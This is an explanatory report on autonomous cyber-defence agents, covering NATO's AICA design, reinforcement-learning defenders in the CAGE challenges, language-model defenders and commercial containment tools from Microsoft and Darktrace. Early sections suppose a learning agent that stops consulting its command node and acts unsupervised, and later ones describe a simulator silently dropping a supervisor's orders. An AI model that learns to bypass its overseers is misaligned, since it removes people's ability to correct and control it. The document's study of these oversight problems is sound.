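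In its chapter in the book edited by Jajodia and colleagues, the group also predicts that agents defending vast, constantly changing military networks will evolve into "more and more unknown, less and less controllable and maintainable states". Such agents might become less effective or cause harm that nobody can contain. The group contrasts these networks with small numbers of carefully managed vehicles, so the warning is not directly about an agent on a single truck. But a lone agent that learns would pose a similar problem, because nobody could watch it change while it was out of contact.

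De Lucia and colleagues warn that, after enough unanswered messages, Blue-17 might learn that contacting its command node is pointless.

This could happen without any fault in the learning. With invented numbers, suppose an answer from headquarters is worth 10 points to the agent and the delay caused by asking costs 1. If *p* is the chance of an answer, the expected value of asking is

10*p* − 1

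On a jammed battlefield, where headquarters answers one request in twenty, asking is worth −0.5, so the agent learns to stop asking. When the truck returns to base, headquarters might answer nine requests in ten, and asking would be worth 8. But an agent that no longer asks gets no answers, so it can't discover that its estimate is out of date. It would keep acting without consulting its supervisors, even though nobody had decided to exclude them.

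A rule that the agent must always ask before certain actions would prevent this, provided that learning could not change the rule. The NATO report leaves open how far an agent should be allowed to alter its own goals. It also notes that training changes an agent, so NATO would need new ways to certify it. The same applies to an agent that has been learning in a truck for a month.

### Which safeguards survive a lost connection

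The designers propose several safeguards against these risks, but some of them require a connection, and the agent is needed mainly for when there isn't one.

| Safeguard | What happens when the agent is cut off |
|---|---|
| Ask a human supervisor before a risky action | Nobody answers, and the agent decides |
| Adjust the agent's goals or give it new examples while it runs | Impossible until the connection returns |
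| Set goals, limits and rules of engagement beforehand | They still apply, but headquarters cannot correct them |
| Enter a fail-safe mode or self-destruct | Still possible, but may leave the vehicle undefended |
| Restrict copying to other devices | A rule that deletes stray copies still works; a vote by neighbouring devices may not |
| Check that nobody has tampered with the agent | Some checks work on board, but they do not test whether its learning was sound |

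The safeguards that remain are mostly decisions people made before the mission. They are useful, but they cannot cover unforeseen situations, which are why the designers wanted an autonomous agent. The enemy may also be able to exploit self-destruction by using malware to trigger it with false signs that the agent has been compromised.

An agent most needs human help when its diagnosis is uncertain. De Lucia and colleagues suggest that a less autonomous version could refer uncertain cases to an analyst and act alone only when its confidence is high. This is sensible while the agent can reach the analyst, but if the connection is lost, Blue-17 has to either act on an uncertain diagnosis or leave the malware running.

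Kott thinks that human intervention in real time would probably make things worse. He compares the agent to a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road, and says the passenger, who has driven less since buying the car, should not grab the wheel. He argues that people are even less suited to cyber defence, because there is too much information and events are too brief. He would have people shape the agent beforehand, watch how it behaves and adjust its goals without rushing.

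The comparison is convincing for decisions that take a second or two, but much less so for a question such as whether the truck can do without its radio for ten minutes. The truck's commander needs no training in computer security to answer that, and probably knows better than the agent whether the convoy is waiting for a message. The 2019 requirements call for both local and remote people to be able to direct the agent. On a vehicle with a crew, local control may be the best safeguard available, because it still works when the radio is jammed. It doesn't help on a drone, and in a firefight the commander may be too busy to use it.

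Restricting learning would help on both. Kott and colleagues describe three options for a mission: the agent does not learn, it records what happens without changing its behaviour, or it learns and changes its behaviour during the mission. The second looks like the best choice for an agent out of contact. Its behaviour would be the same when it returned, and its supervisors could use the record to decide what it should learn. But the agent could not adapt if an enemy changed tactics during the mission. The designers regard adapting as essential, and their requirements call for learning both during and between operations.

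### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to prototypes

In August 2016, a month before the NATO group started work, seven machines competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Without human help, they had to find flaws in a set of programs, patch their own copies and attack their rivals' copies. A machine lost points while a program was out of service for patching, and lost more if the patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions. It could therefore score higher by leaving a flaw unpatched. In the contest's successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to results DARPA announced in August 2025.

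Theron and colleagues list Mayhem, which won the 2016 contest, among the research related to their own. But the NATO agent has to defeat malware that is already inside a system, while the contest machines looked for flaws and repaired them. A repair is easier to test, because anyone can rerun the old attack on the patched program, whereas malware that has gone quiet may have been defeated or may be hiding. Still, the contest penalised every interruption that a defence caused, and a test of the NATO agent should do the same.

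The early prototypes covered small parts of the design. One in the 2019 report was built to deceive malware. It recognised known samples by their digital fingerprints and had one prepared response, which was to plant fake saved passwords for a file-transfer program where the malware would find them. Such a system can be useful, but it is much closer to an autonomic defence than to an agent that can handle unexpected situations.

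After IST-152 finished, an international working group took over the research. By 2023, it had a fuller prototype, AICAproto21, assembled from open-source software. According to Kott, the prototype showed that an agent could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action. This is evidence that the parts can work together, but little evidence of whether the agent would choose well between several responses or survive an enemy trying to mislead it. Kott's overview also introduces case studies of an agent for the front line, where computing power and connections are limited, and of "sentinel" agents that monitor a system and locate an attack within it.

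Much of the rest was only a design in the 2019 report. The report postponed the details of how agents negotiate, how an agent revises a plan partway through and how it monitors its own security. Its list of unsolved problems includes how people should work with the agents, and when and how to overrule an agent's goals.

The report also proposed a research programme in three phases. The first would take about two years and end by comparing the agent's plans for repairing a compromised system with those of experienced human defenders. In the second, lasting about three years, the agent would have to restore a system after the malware changed its behaviour, within a few attempts at learning. The third would take three to four years and cover cooperation between agents, dealings with people and trustworthiness. If the work had begun in 2019 and kept to schedule, the third phase would still be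 under way in 2026. This order makes sense for engineers who want something working early, but it means building an agent that can act and learn before settling how people will control it.

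## Defenders trained by reinforcement learning in simulated networks

The NATO group wanted its agent to learn from experience, but a new agent has none and would not be allowed to practise on a working fuel depot. Since about 2021, researchers have instead trained defenders in simulated networks. They use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well.

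### How the learning works

Kreidl and Frazier had to give their controller a model of how an attack unfolds, but a reinforcement learner can work without such a model if it has a simulator to train in. Like their controller, it cannot observe the network's true state *s*ₜ at step *t*, only an observation *o*ₜ, such as a set of alerts. It then takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a reward *r*ₜ, a number that rates the result.

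The defender's policy, written π(*a* | *o*), gives the probability of each action after each observation. The policy is usually a neural network, a program with thousands of numbers that training adjusts.

A good action may pay off only later. Cutting off the depot's server interrupts the fuel orders now but may save the backups in an hour. The defender therefore learns to increase the discounted return, which counts later rewards as well as the next one:

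*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps away still counts for 37 per cent of its value. If it is 0.9, the same penalty counts for almost nothing, and the defender has no reason to avoid it. The objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

maximise *J*(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ*r*ₜ]

Here E is the average over everything uncertain, such as the intruder's choices and the sensors' mistakes.

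The most common training method in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works in rounds. In each round, the program runs the current policy against a batch of simulated attacks. For every action taken, it estimates an advantage *A*, which is how much better things went than a second neural network had predicted. It then adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

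The risk is overreaction, because restoring a server may have looked brilliant only because the intruder happened to blunder. PPO limits the change in each round by maximising the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. Suppose the policy restores a server 10 per cent of the time in some situation, and doing so turned out well. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability to 12 per cent improves the result of the formula, but raising it further adds nothing. The policy has no incentive to jump to 90 per cent because of one lucky batch.

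*Ask the Expert* (2026), which adds guidance from a language model to this training, used an ε of 0.2, a γ of 0.99 and 2,048 steps per round. Training takes many rounds. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) trained some of its defenders for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 attacks of 100 steps each, which is more attacks than any organisation could stage on a real network.

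### A simulated factory

Most of this research uses the Cyber Operations Research Gym, or CybORG, a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. A "gym" takes an action from a defender, works out the result, and returns an observation and a reward. People who know machine learning can therefore train a defender without knowing how to build a network.

CybORG is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public contests run by the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research. The first began in August 2021.

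*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, which ran from April to July 2022. Its network supports a factory and has 13 computers in three sections. The first section holds ordinary users' computers, the second enterprise servers, and the third the operational server that the factory depends on. The attacker starts with full control of one user's computer, and the defender cannot remove it from there.

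The attacker follows one of three scripts. "B-line" has the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. "Meander" explores, trying to take over every computer in a section before moving to the next. "Sleep" does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves the network alone when there is no attack.

At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can monitor the whole network, analyse one computer, or plant a decoy service to waste the attacker's time. It can also "remove" an intruder who does not yet have full control of a computer, or "restore" the computer to a clean copy, which always gets the intruder out but interrupts whatever the computer was doing.

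### What a restored server costs

The reward for each step of the second challenge is

*R* = −0.1(*H* − 1) − *S* − *B* − 10*I*

*H* and *S* are the numbers of ordinary computers and servers, respectively, that the intruder fully controls. *B* is 1 if the defender restores something, and *I* is 1 if the intruder disrupts the operational server. The "− 1" leaves out the computer that the defender cannot win back, and a perfect score is zero.

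These numbers determine how much service the defender should give up for security. One restore carries the same penalty as leaving a server under the intruder's control for one step, or an ordinary computer for ten. The table applies the formula to an invented attack and two simple defences, one that does nothing and one that restores a server the step after the intruder takes it.

| Step | Doing nothing | Reward | Restoring servers | Reward |
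|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder takes a second user's computer | −0.1 | The same | −0.1 |
| 2 | Intruder looks for a way to the servers | −0.1 | The same | −0.1 |
| 3 | Intruder takes an enterprise server | −1.1 | The same | −1.1 |
| 4 | Intruder explores from the server | −1.1 | Defender restores the server | −1.1 |
| 5 | Intruder takes the operational server | −2.1 | Intruder breaks in again, without full control | −0.1 |
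| 6 | Intruder disrupts the operational server | −12.1 | Intruder regains full control | −1.1 |
| Total | | −16.6 | | −3.6 |

At step 4 the two defences score the same, and the restore improves the score only in later steps, so the defender has to learn from the whole return. The result also depends on the penalty for a restore. If it were 20 points instead of 1, the second defence would total −22.6 and doing nothing would score better. The break-even penalty here is 14 points, but it would be higher in a longer attack, because the intruder could disrupt the operational server again at every step.

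*Beyond CAGE* (2022) reproduces the organisers' baseline scores, in which the length of the simulated attack affected whether restoring computers was better than doing nothing. Against Meander, a hand-written rule that restores computers scored worse than doing nothing over 30 steps (−44.3 versus −39.3) but much better over 100 steps (−192.6 versus −972.4).

### The winning entries

Kiely and colleagues ran each entry 1,000 times against each attacker at each of three run lengths. The table gives average scores over 100 steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two entries.

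| Defence | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −1,134.0 | −972.4 |
| Random actions | −726.9 | −566.4 |
| Restore rule | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Organisers' PPO defender | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| Best hierarchical entry | −14.0 to −13.5 | −16.8 to −16.4 |
| Best ensemble entry | −11.8 to −11.0 | −19.7 to −19.1 |

The hierarchical entry had the best overall record. A hierarchical design has several policies, each trained against a different attacker, and a selector that identifies the attacker and switches to the matching policy. In an ensemble, many policies vote on each action. The hierarchical entry mostly analysed computers and removed intruders early, while the ensemble entry relied on decoys, which take one step to set up and usually waste at least two of the attacker's steps.

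Learning beat the hand-written rule by a factor of more than ten, but the entrants knew the attackers' scripts in advance and could train against them. A selector that has learned to tell B-line from Meander cannot respond well to an intruder who behaves like neither, as nearly every intruder at the depot would.

The winning software was also small. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had about 21,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 8.2 million in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The winning software considered only 36 of the available actions. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page names the winning team as CardiffUni.

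### Five defenders and a changing mission

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, released in February 2024, is harder than the earlier challenges and has a more military setting, a base that coordinates drone patrols. Five defenders each protect part of the network, and some of them can exchange eight-bit messages. The number of computers changes from one run to the next. Simulated staff work on them, set off false alarms and occasionally let an intruder in by opening a phishing email. Actions now take time, and restoring a computer occupies a defender for five steps.

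The penalties change with the mission. In one operational zone, the defender normally loses 1 point for each piece of work that a user cannot do, but loses 10 while the mission there is under way. At the depot, the equivalent would be a much larger penalty for disrupted fuel orders on the night a convoy leaves. The organisers score a team by its average over 100 runs of 500 steps each.

Two teams of defenders have become the standard for comparison. KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of connected items, scored −193.68 on the leaderboard. H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical system, scored −129.53 according to its developers. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran both and got −191.34 and −131.34, which supports the published scores.

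The scores are harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every restore a defender orders, a penalty not listed in the challenge's reward tables. In a direct comparison, H-MARL led KEEP by 50.89 points, and 40.3 of these came from the penalty. Restoring less often can be an advantage, since a restore interrupts someone's work, but a team that relied on the published tables would not have known about the penalty. H-MARL's developers did know that Restore carried a penalty.

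The top two entries on the leaderboard are also too close to rank reliably. They are 4.65 points apart, while two runs of the same policy can differ by up to 14.9. Scores vary even more when a policy is retrained. After Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program, they trained it from scratch three times and got scores ranging from −316.72 to −189.97. Each score describes only one trained copy, so an organisation that repeats the same training may get a much worse defender.

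Their most interesting finding for human control came from a rule that stood in for a supervisor and ordered restores based on the intruder's true location. Facing a more aggressive attacker, KEEP carried out only 60.5 per cent of these orders and H-MARL 35.8 per cent. The simulator had discarded almost all the others, without reporting an error, because the defender was busy. When the rule waited until a defender was free, about 99 per cent of its orders were carried out, and the scores improved by 173 and 316 points respectively. This is a quirk of one simulator, but it would be a serious fault in a real system, because an officer on the loop who orders the software to stop needs to know whether the order took effect.

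### Language models on the same task

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), Castro, Campbell and colleagues tested language models in the fourth challenge. At each step, their software turned a defender's observation into English and asked the model for an action and a reason. A team run entirely by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored an average of −2,547 across several attackers. A team trained by reinforcement learning, using the researchers' own version of KEEP, averaged −493.

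The trained team was also about 104 times faster, taking 45 seconds where the language models took 78 minutes. But if those times cover both runs in each experiment, a language model took about a second per decision, which is still quick enough for a server that takes several minutes to restore.

The comparison was uneven, and each setting had only two runs. The trained team had practised on the reward, but the language models' prompt left out any mention of one. It also left out the option to do nothing and described how Restore disrupts users, which may be why the models avoided Restore. Castro and colleagues deliberately wrote the prompt this way to see how a model reasons about a realistic incident. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, so the scores are poor evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

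Some of the failures were nonetheless real. The models sometimes misread which defender had sent a message, or changed the meaning of an action. The language-model team scored worse than no defence at all against an attacker intent on disruption. Castro and colleagues partly blamed the reward, which penalises lost service but may barely penalise an intruder who fully controls a computer without disrupting anyone's work. A spy reading the depot's fuel orders would lower the score only a little. The second challenge would have penalised the defenders for that spy at every step, so two contests from the same organisers weigh security against service quite differently.

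Language models have an advantage that the scores don't measure. An officer can tell a model in one sentence that a convoy leaves at four. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can use that fact only if its designers gave it an input for convoys and simulated enough of them during training.

### The British programme

From March 2022 to March 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded a research programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, led by the engineering company Frazer-Nash. The programme supported *CybORG++* (2024), which provided a debugged version of the second CAGE challenge and a separate simulator called MiniCAGE.

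Its most notable claim concerns an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. At the depot, these would open valves and run the pumps that fill the trucks. Restoring one by mistake could stop a pump halfway through a delivery, so a defender must consider the machinery as well as the data.

Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports that the programme gave a "world-first demonstration" of autonomous cyber defence in a representative military system of this kind. "Representative" suggests a realistic stand-in rather than equipment in service. The company also describes two approaches in which several trained agents work together, and prototypes for dividing work between people and machines. Military users evaluated these prototypes so that researchers could explore how different modes of autonomy affect trust.

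This account comes from the lead contractor, which has an interest in the result. It does not describe the attack or the size of the system, or indicate whether a person approved the actions. It gives no success rate, count of harmful mistakes, or comparison with rules or human operators. The demonstration is evidence that someone connected a trained defender to something like real equipment and that it worked at least once. Frazer-Nash claims only to have provided evidence of feasibility and identified the main challenges for operational use.

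### How performance drops when conditions change

Simulators leave out most of what makes a real network difficult. In the second CAGE challenge, the defender receives only four bits of data about each computer, and its input has room for at most 13 computers. Lohn and colleagues point out that on a real network, every setting on every device is a possible action. Ten computers with ten programs each, and ten settings per program, give a thousand possible actions.

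Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much performance a trained defender loses when it moves from these simulators to a working network, though researchers have measured the effect of smaller changes.

Rice and colleagues kept the simulator and the defenders the same but changed the attacker's behaviour. The new attacker took full control of computers faster, returned more often to those it already controlled, and spent more of its time disrupting services. Both defenders lost about six times as many points as before.

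In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the attacker and trained it on the results of its earlier attempts. Four leading defenders for the fourth challenge scored 628 per cent worse on average against it than against the usual scripted attacker. The attacker could rehearse against defenders that never changed, which most intruders cannot do. An enemy with a stolen copy of the depot's software could, however, and Lohn and colleagues list protection against theft among the requirements for real use.

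*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) moved trained policies from one simulator to another without retraining. The policies attack networks rather than defend them, so the results are only indirect evidence about defenders.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A more disruptive attacker, against KEEP (Rice and colleagues) | −187 | −1,116 |
| The same attacker, against H-MARL (Rice and colleagues) | −136 | −843 |
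| An attacker that learns, against four defenders (Masukawa and colleagues) | Score with the usual script | 628% worse on average |
| A similar simulator, for an attacking policy (Saika and colleagues) | 99.1% of attempts succeed | 47.4% succeed |

The fall in the last row came after the researchers translated the observations and actions by hand between fairly similar simulators. When they added a learned translation, the gap shrank from 52 percentage points to 15 because success in the original simulator fell to 60.5 per cent, while success in the new one stayed about the same, at 45.2 per cent. The learned translation did much better on a less similar simulator, where it raised the success rate from zero to 20 out of 20.

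Castro and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. Their trained team scored about equally well against several scripted attackers, though with only two runs for each.

### Emulation, varied training and hard limits

Researchers have responded to these problems in three main ways, the first of which is emulation. An emulated network runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines, so the defender has to deal with real logs and delays. It is much slower than a simulator, so it is better suited to testing a policy than to training one from scratch. The computers are realistic, but someone still has to invent the attacker and the staff. Saika and colleagues report that transferred policies behaved much like native ones on emulated machines. This similarity does not show that the policies succeeded, and the researchers leave their full emulation results to later work.

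Training a defender on many networks and against many attackers keeps it from relying on the details of one. The fourth CAGE challenge varies its layout for this reason, but KEEP's released training program used a single layout. Rice and colleagues compared the two methods and found that training on one layout led at every check until the last, when it finished 70.4 points behind training on fresh layouts. They trained only once with each method, however, and their other results show how much one training run can differ from another. Training against attackers that learn might help too. Masukawa and colleagues suggest using their platform for this, but have yet to show that it produces a sturdier defender.

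Hard limits are the most dependable safeguard because they do not rely on what the policy has learned. A program between the policy and the network removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. H-MARL has a simple version, which blocks every action except waiting while a defender is busy. The depot could use the same mechanism to forbid restoring the fuel-order server unless the standby is running. This limit would apply even in an attack unlike anything in training. It would not ensure good choices among the remaining actions, and it would fail if the software wrongly registered the standby as running.

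### What has changed since 2023

In a June 2023 assessment for the Alan Turing Institute in London and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and colleagues concluded that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operational use. They had reviewed the literature and interviewed 23 experts. They called existing capabilities rudimentary and thought the field was years away from achieving its full ambition.

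Their description of the research has dated. The simulations they examined had one defender and a fixed layout, while the main contest now has five defenders, a changing mission and users who get in the way. Language models are now possible defenders alongside trained policies. Researchers have also begun to attack trained defenders seriously and to audit the tests, which may prove more useful than another record score. Less has changed on the central point. Rice and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

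### Where people made the decisions

A trained defender chooses its own actions, but people set the reward that defines a good one. Bates and colleagues tested how much this matters by training defenders on different rewards. They used MiniCAGE and Dstl's simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 computers and 25 training runs for each condition. To compare the defenders fairly, they counted every computer the intruder took, including those the defender won back within the same step, which the usual score misses.

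In Yawning Titan, one of the simplest rewards worked best. It gave the defender a point when the intruder held no computers, took a point away when the intruder held them all, and otherwise gave nothing. Defenders trained on it lost fewer computers on average than those penalised for each compromised computer and each action. Such simple rewards could also produce defenders that made little use of the actions with larger penalties under the more detailed reward, even though the simple rewards did not penalise actions. A reward that only penalised total defeat did worst. The attacker followed one fixed strategy throughout, so it is uncertain whether the best reward would keep its advantage against an attacker that adapts.

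A simple reward avoids many doubtful numerical weights, but it still assumes that a clean network is the goal. An officer with a convoy on the road might prefer to keep an infected server running until the last fuel order has gone out. A reward for keeping the network clean would not encourage a defender to learn to make that choice.

The CAGE challenges' designers also chose which actions a defender can take. It can analyse, deceive, remove and restore, but it cannot telephone the stores clerk or ask the duty officer for approval, so it cannot learn when to consult a person. The designers chose the attacker as well, and a defender that does well against the B-line attacker has shown only that it can be trusted against intruders who behave like B-line.

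People make these decisions before the defender is deployed, often years earlier and in another organisation. If the depot's officer thinks a one-point penalty for restoring the fuel-order server is far too low, someone has to retrain the defender with a different penalty and test the new copy. Changing the number in the reward does not change the behaviour of an already trained defender.

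## Automatic containment in commercial networks

While researchers trained defenders in simulators, security companies deployed more limited products on live networks. These products disable accounts and cut computers off from the network without waiting for approval. Microsoft's version, automatic attack disruption, is part of its Defender security software, which monitors customers' computers, accounts and email. Darktrace, a British security company, sells a rival product called Autonomous Response.

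Both products mainly try to contain an attack by stopping the intruder from getting further. They leave staff to find out what happened and repair the damage.

### From the first alert to an isolated computer

According to Microsoft, Defender first combines signals from many sources into one incident, then works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and finally acts on them. At the depot, Defender would combine the unusual login, the deleted backups and the rewritten files into one incident centred on the stores clerk's account.

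Defender can respond in several ways, which differ in how much work they interrupt:

- disabling a user suspends the account
- containing a user leaves the account open but blocks its access to protected computers
- containing a device blocks communication with a suspicious computer
- isolating a device cuts off most of a compromised computer's own network traffic.

Isolation is the newest of these. Microsoft illustrates it with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team.

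| Time | What happened at QNET |
|---|---|
| 08:30 to 09:22 | A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more software from the attacker |
| 09:23:20 | The fetched software ran, and two detection engines raised alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | Defender combined the alerts and chose isolation |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure began |
| 09:25:28 | The computer was off the network |

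Microsoft measured this at 128 seconds from the first alert, of which Defender took 102 to reach a decision and 26 to carry it out. That is faster than most organisations manage. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), conducted for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that 3 per cent of organisations typically respond to a confirmed threat within seconds, 40 per cent within minutes and 38 per cent within hours.

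The headline figure is measured from the first alert, however, and the user had opened the file between one and 53 minutes earlier, so the attacker had longer on the computer than the figure suggests. Microsoft saw no attempt to spread to other machines before the isolation and no malicious activity after it. Isolation probably stopped the attack, because a computer without a network connection cannot download more software. But Microsoft chose this case, and one success cannot show how typical it is. Microsoft claims that it disrupts ransomware attacks in an average of three minutes.

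QNET's staff did nothing during those 128 seconds. Defender normally shows a security team what it has done with a yellow banner and a label on the incident. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the team can also subscribe to emails, and can release a computer or re-enable an account with a click. An isolated computer keeps its link to Defender, so nobody has to visit it, and the isolation ends automatically after a set time. A person is therefore on the loop while the isolation lasts, though QNET's analyst arrived only afterwards.

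### What 99 per cent confidence means

Microsoft says that it maintains a confidence level of 99 per cent or higher for containment. This sounds like the probability that a particular computer is under attack, but Microsoft defines it as the precision of its detectors:

precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false alarms)

At exactly 99 per cent, one detection in a hundred is a false alarm. Microsoft said in November 2025 that attack disruption had disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts "in recent months". If the 99 per cent applied to accounts, Defender would have disabled about 5,000 by mistake in that period. The true number could be much lower, because 99 per cent is a minimum and applies to detectors rather than accounts. Microsoft's overview of the system does not say how many containments were wrong, so customers cannot check the true number.

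One false alarm in a hundred may still be a good bargain. If each correct containment prevents an average loss *L* and each mistaken one does an average amount of harm *M*, containment is worthwhile on balance as long as

0.99*L* > 0.01*M*, or *M* < 99*L*

This is easy to satisfy for the clerk's laptop. For the server that handles the fuel orders, it depends on timing, because an hour offline that might do no harm on a Sunday could strand a convoy on a Monday. Kreidl and Frazier's controller assigned a numerical penalty to stopping a harmless program. Microsoft sets a minimum threshold for all its customers, although it says it blocks critical machines in more specific ways to avoid lost work.

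Precision also leaves out the attacks that a system misses. A very cautious system that acted only on the ten most obvious of a thousand attacks would have a precision of 100 per cent, even though it missed the other 990. The measurement is not independent either, because Microsoft itself decides which detections were correct, combining the outputs of machine learning, correlations between its products and the judgement of its own experts. A harmless pattern that misled the detector might also mislead some of those checks, and the false alarm would then count as a correct detection.

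Other vendor figures are harder to interpret. On an undated page, Microsoft says it disrupts 35,000 incidents a month, and that over 18 months the likelihood of a customer's files being encrypted "decreased by 300%". A fall of more than 100 per cent is impossible, because the likelihood cannot drop below zero. The writer may have meant a threefold fall. In a 2024 report quoted by TechTarget, a trade publication, Microsoft said the share of ransomware attacks reaching encryption had fallen threefold in two years.

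The same report recorded 2.75 times as many ransomware encounters as a year earlier. If encounters grew by that much over the two years, and Microsoft used them to calculate the share, the number of encrypted networks fell by only about 8 per cent (2.75 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.92). Successful containment could explain the falling share, but so could Microsoft counting many more attacks that would have failed anyway.

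### Which parts are learned

Microsoft's system uses machine learning mainly to recognise attacks. Microsoft lists several kinds of trained model, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, and trains them partly on customers' past incidents. People wrote the list of possible actions and set the minimum precision. They also test each new detector in an audit mode before releasing it gradually.

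In the QNET attack, Defender selected isolation as the action most likely to contain the threat immediately. Microsoft does not specify whether a trained model or a written rule determined that selection. Either way, Defender selected from a fixed list, so it is autonomic by the definition used here, and it uses machine learning to determine when to act.

In the earlier depot examples, the people before the loop were the depot's own staff, who wrote the permitted responses. With attack disruption, Microsoft engineers do most of that work. They know far more about ransomware than the duty officer does, but they don't know about tomorrow's convoy.

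Darktrace relies more on learning. Its software learns how each device normally behaves, which the company calls the device's "pattern of life". The responses Darktrace lists range from blocking one kind of connection to cutting off a device completely. The software can also restrict a device to its normal behaviour, or to that of similar devices, and block everything else. In *self-learning AI For the modern network*, Darktrace claims that the product picks the best response "in milliseconds" based on the event, its context and limits set by people.

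Holding a device to its normal behaviour is the hardest of these responses to classify. A person has approved the type of response, but the machine has learned which connections to allow. Nobody at the depot would have listed the ones that the infected server could keep. This puts Darktrace's product closer to autonomous than Microsoft's, although Darktrace's still has a fixed set of actions.

The approach has an advantage for the depot, because ordinary fuel orders are normal and could continue during an attack. But in an emergency, legitimate work can be abnormal. If a unit moves without warning and the clerk sends three hundred orders in an hour to a base the depot has never supplied, the software could block them as abnormal when they matter most. A patient intruder's activity can also become part of what the software classifies as normal, which is the gradual mistraining that SARA's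 designers feared.

### The controls left to customers

Attack disruption is built into Defender and on by default. Microsoft announced that organisations receive it once they connect their computers to Defender for Endpoint. An organisation can exempt particular accounts, groups of computers and network addresses, but to opt out entirely it has to open a support case and explain why.

The approval settings are easy to misread. Administrators give each group of computers an automation level, and some levels have "semi" in their name. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* says that the strictest of these requires approval for "all remediation actions". But Microsoft's setup instructions say that attack disruption can act at the "semi" level without manual approval. The first page may use "remediation" to mean only actions such as deleting files,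 but an officer who read only that page could reasonably believe that nothing would isolate the fuel-order server without a telephone call.

The "no automated response" level exempts a group of computers, but it also turns off automatic investigation of them. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken the protection. This advice serves Microsoft's interest, but it is sound in one respect, because an account that the software is not allowed to disable is especially useful to an attacker who steals it.

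Customers' own automation can also interfere with containment. Microsoft warns that a program which regularly checks that every current employee has a working account may re-enable an account that containment has disabled, letting the intruder back in during the attack. A simulator with a single defender would never produce this failure, because it arises from two programs that each work as their owners intended.

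Microsoft stresses that staff can undo every automatic action. But someone with the right permissions has to be available to do it, and restoring a suspended account doesn't make up for the orders that the clerk couldn't send in the meantime.

Darktrace offers an approval mode called Human Confirmation. It says customers can also let the software act alone only at certain times, on certain devices or in response to certain events. The depot could require approval during the day, when the duty officer and the clerks are at their desks, and let the software act alone at night. According to a customer story published by Darktrace, AAA Washington, a motoring organisation that described itself as risk-averse, began in the approval mode.

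Requiring human approval can delay containment when staff are offline, as one of Darktrace's own cases suggests. A customer in Human Confirmation mode had a device infected with XorDDoS, malware that uses infected computers to flood websites with traffic. Darktrace reports that the customer quarantined the device by hand a few hours after the breach, probably because it was early morning and staff were not yet online. In all, the company detected hundreds of thousands of attempts by the malware to contact its controllers. Darktrace claims that autonomous mode would have prevented the attack entirely. This is an overstatement, because the software reacts to unusual behaviour and cannot prevent what came before it, but in autonomous mode it would not have had to wait for staff.

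### How many organisations let the machine act

Darktrace says that 85 per cent of its customers now use detection and autonomous response together. That figure presumably includes customers in Human Confirmation mode, so it does not show how many let the software act alone. The company also says that many customers switch to full autonomy within weeks, but it gives no number.

Darktrace's general survey of the industry, *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), gives a very different impression. Only 14 per cent of respondents said that AI in their security operations centre could act independently, including taking some steps to fix a problem. Another 70 per cent said that it could act with human approval, and 13 per cent that it could only recommend actions. Darktrace surveyed 1,500 professionals. It sells this kind of product, so any bias would probably be towards a higher figure for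 independent action.

Lemon similarly found that automated response was fully integrated at 13 per cent of organisations, down from 16 per cent a year earlier, and partly integrated at 66 per cent. He thought caution about false positives and business impact had likely caused the fall. But the survey seems to have had about 300 respondents, judging by its breakdown by industry, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. The survey also measured full integration, which is not quite the same as responding without approval.

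Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a higher figure from a survey by the security company Kai, in which 32 per cent of organisations allowed automatic remediation without approval. But the survey concerned vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that organisations patch before anyone exploits them. Patching at the wrong moment can also break things, but staff can usually schedule it for a quiet hour, which they cannot do when responding to an intruder on the network.

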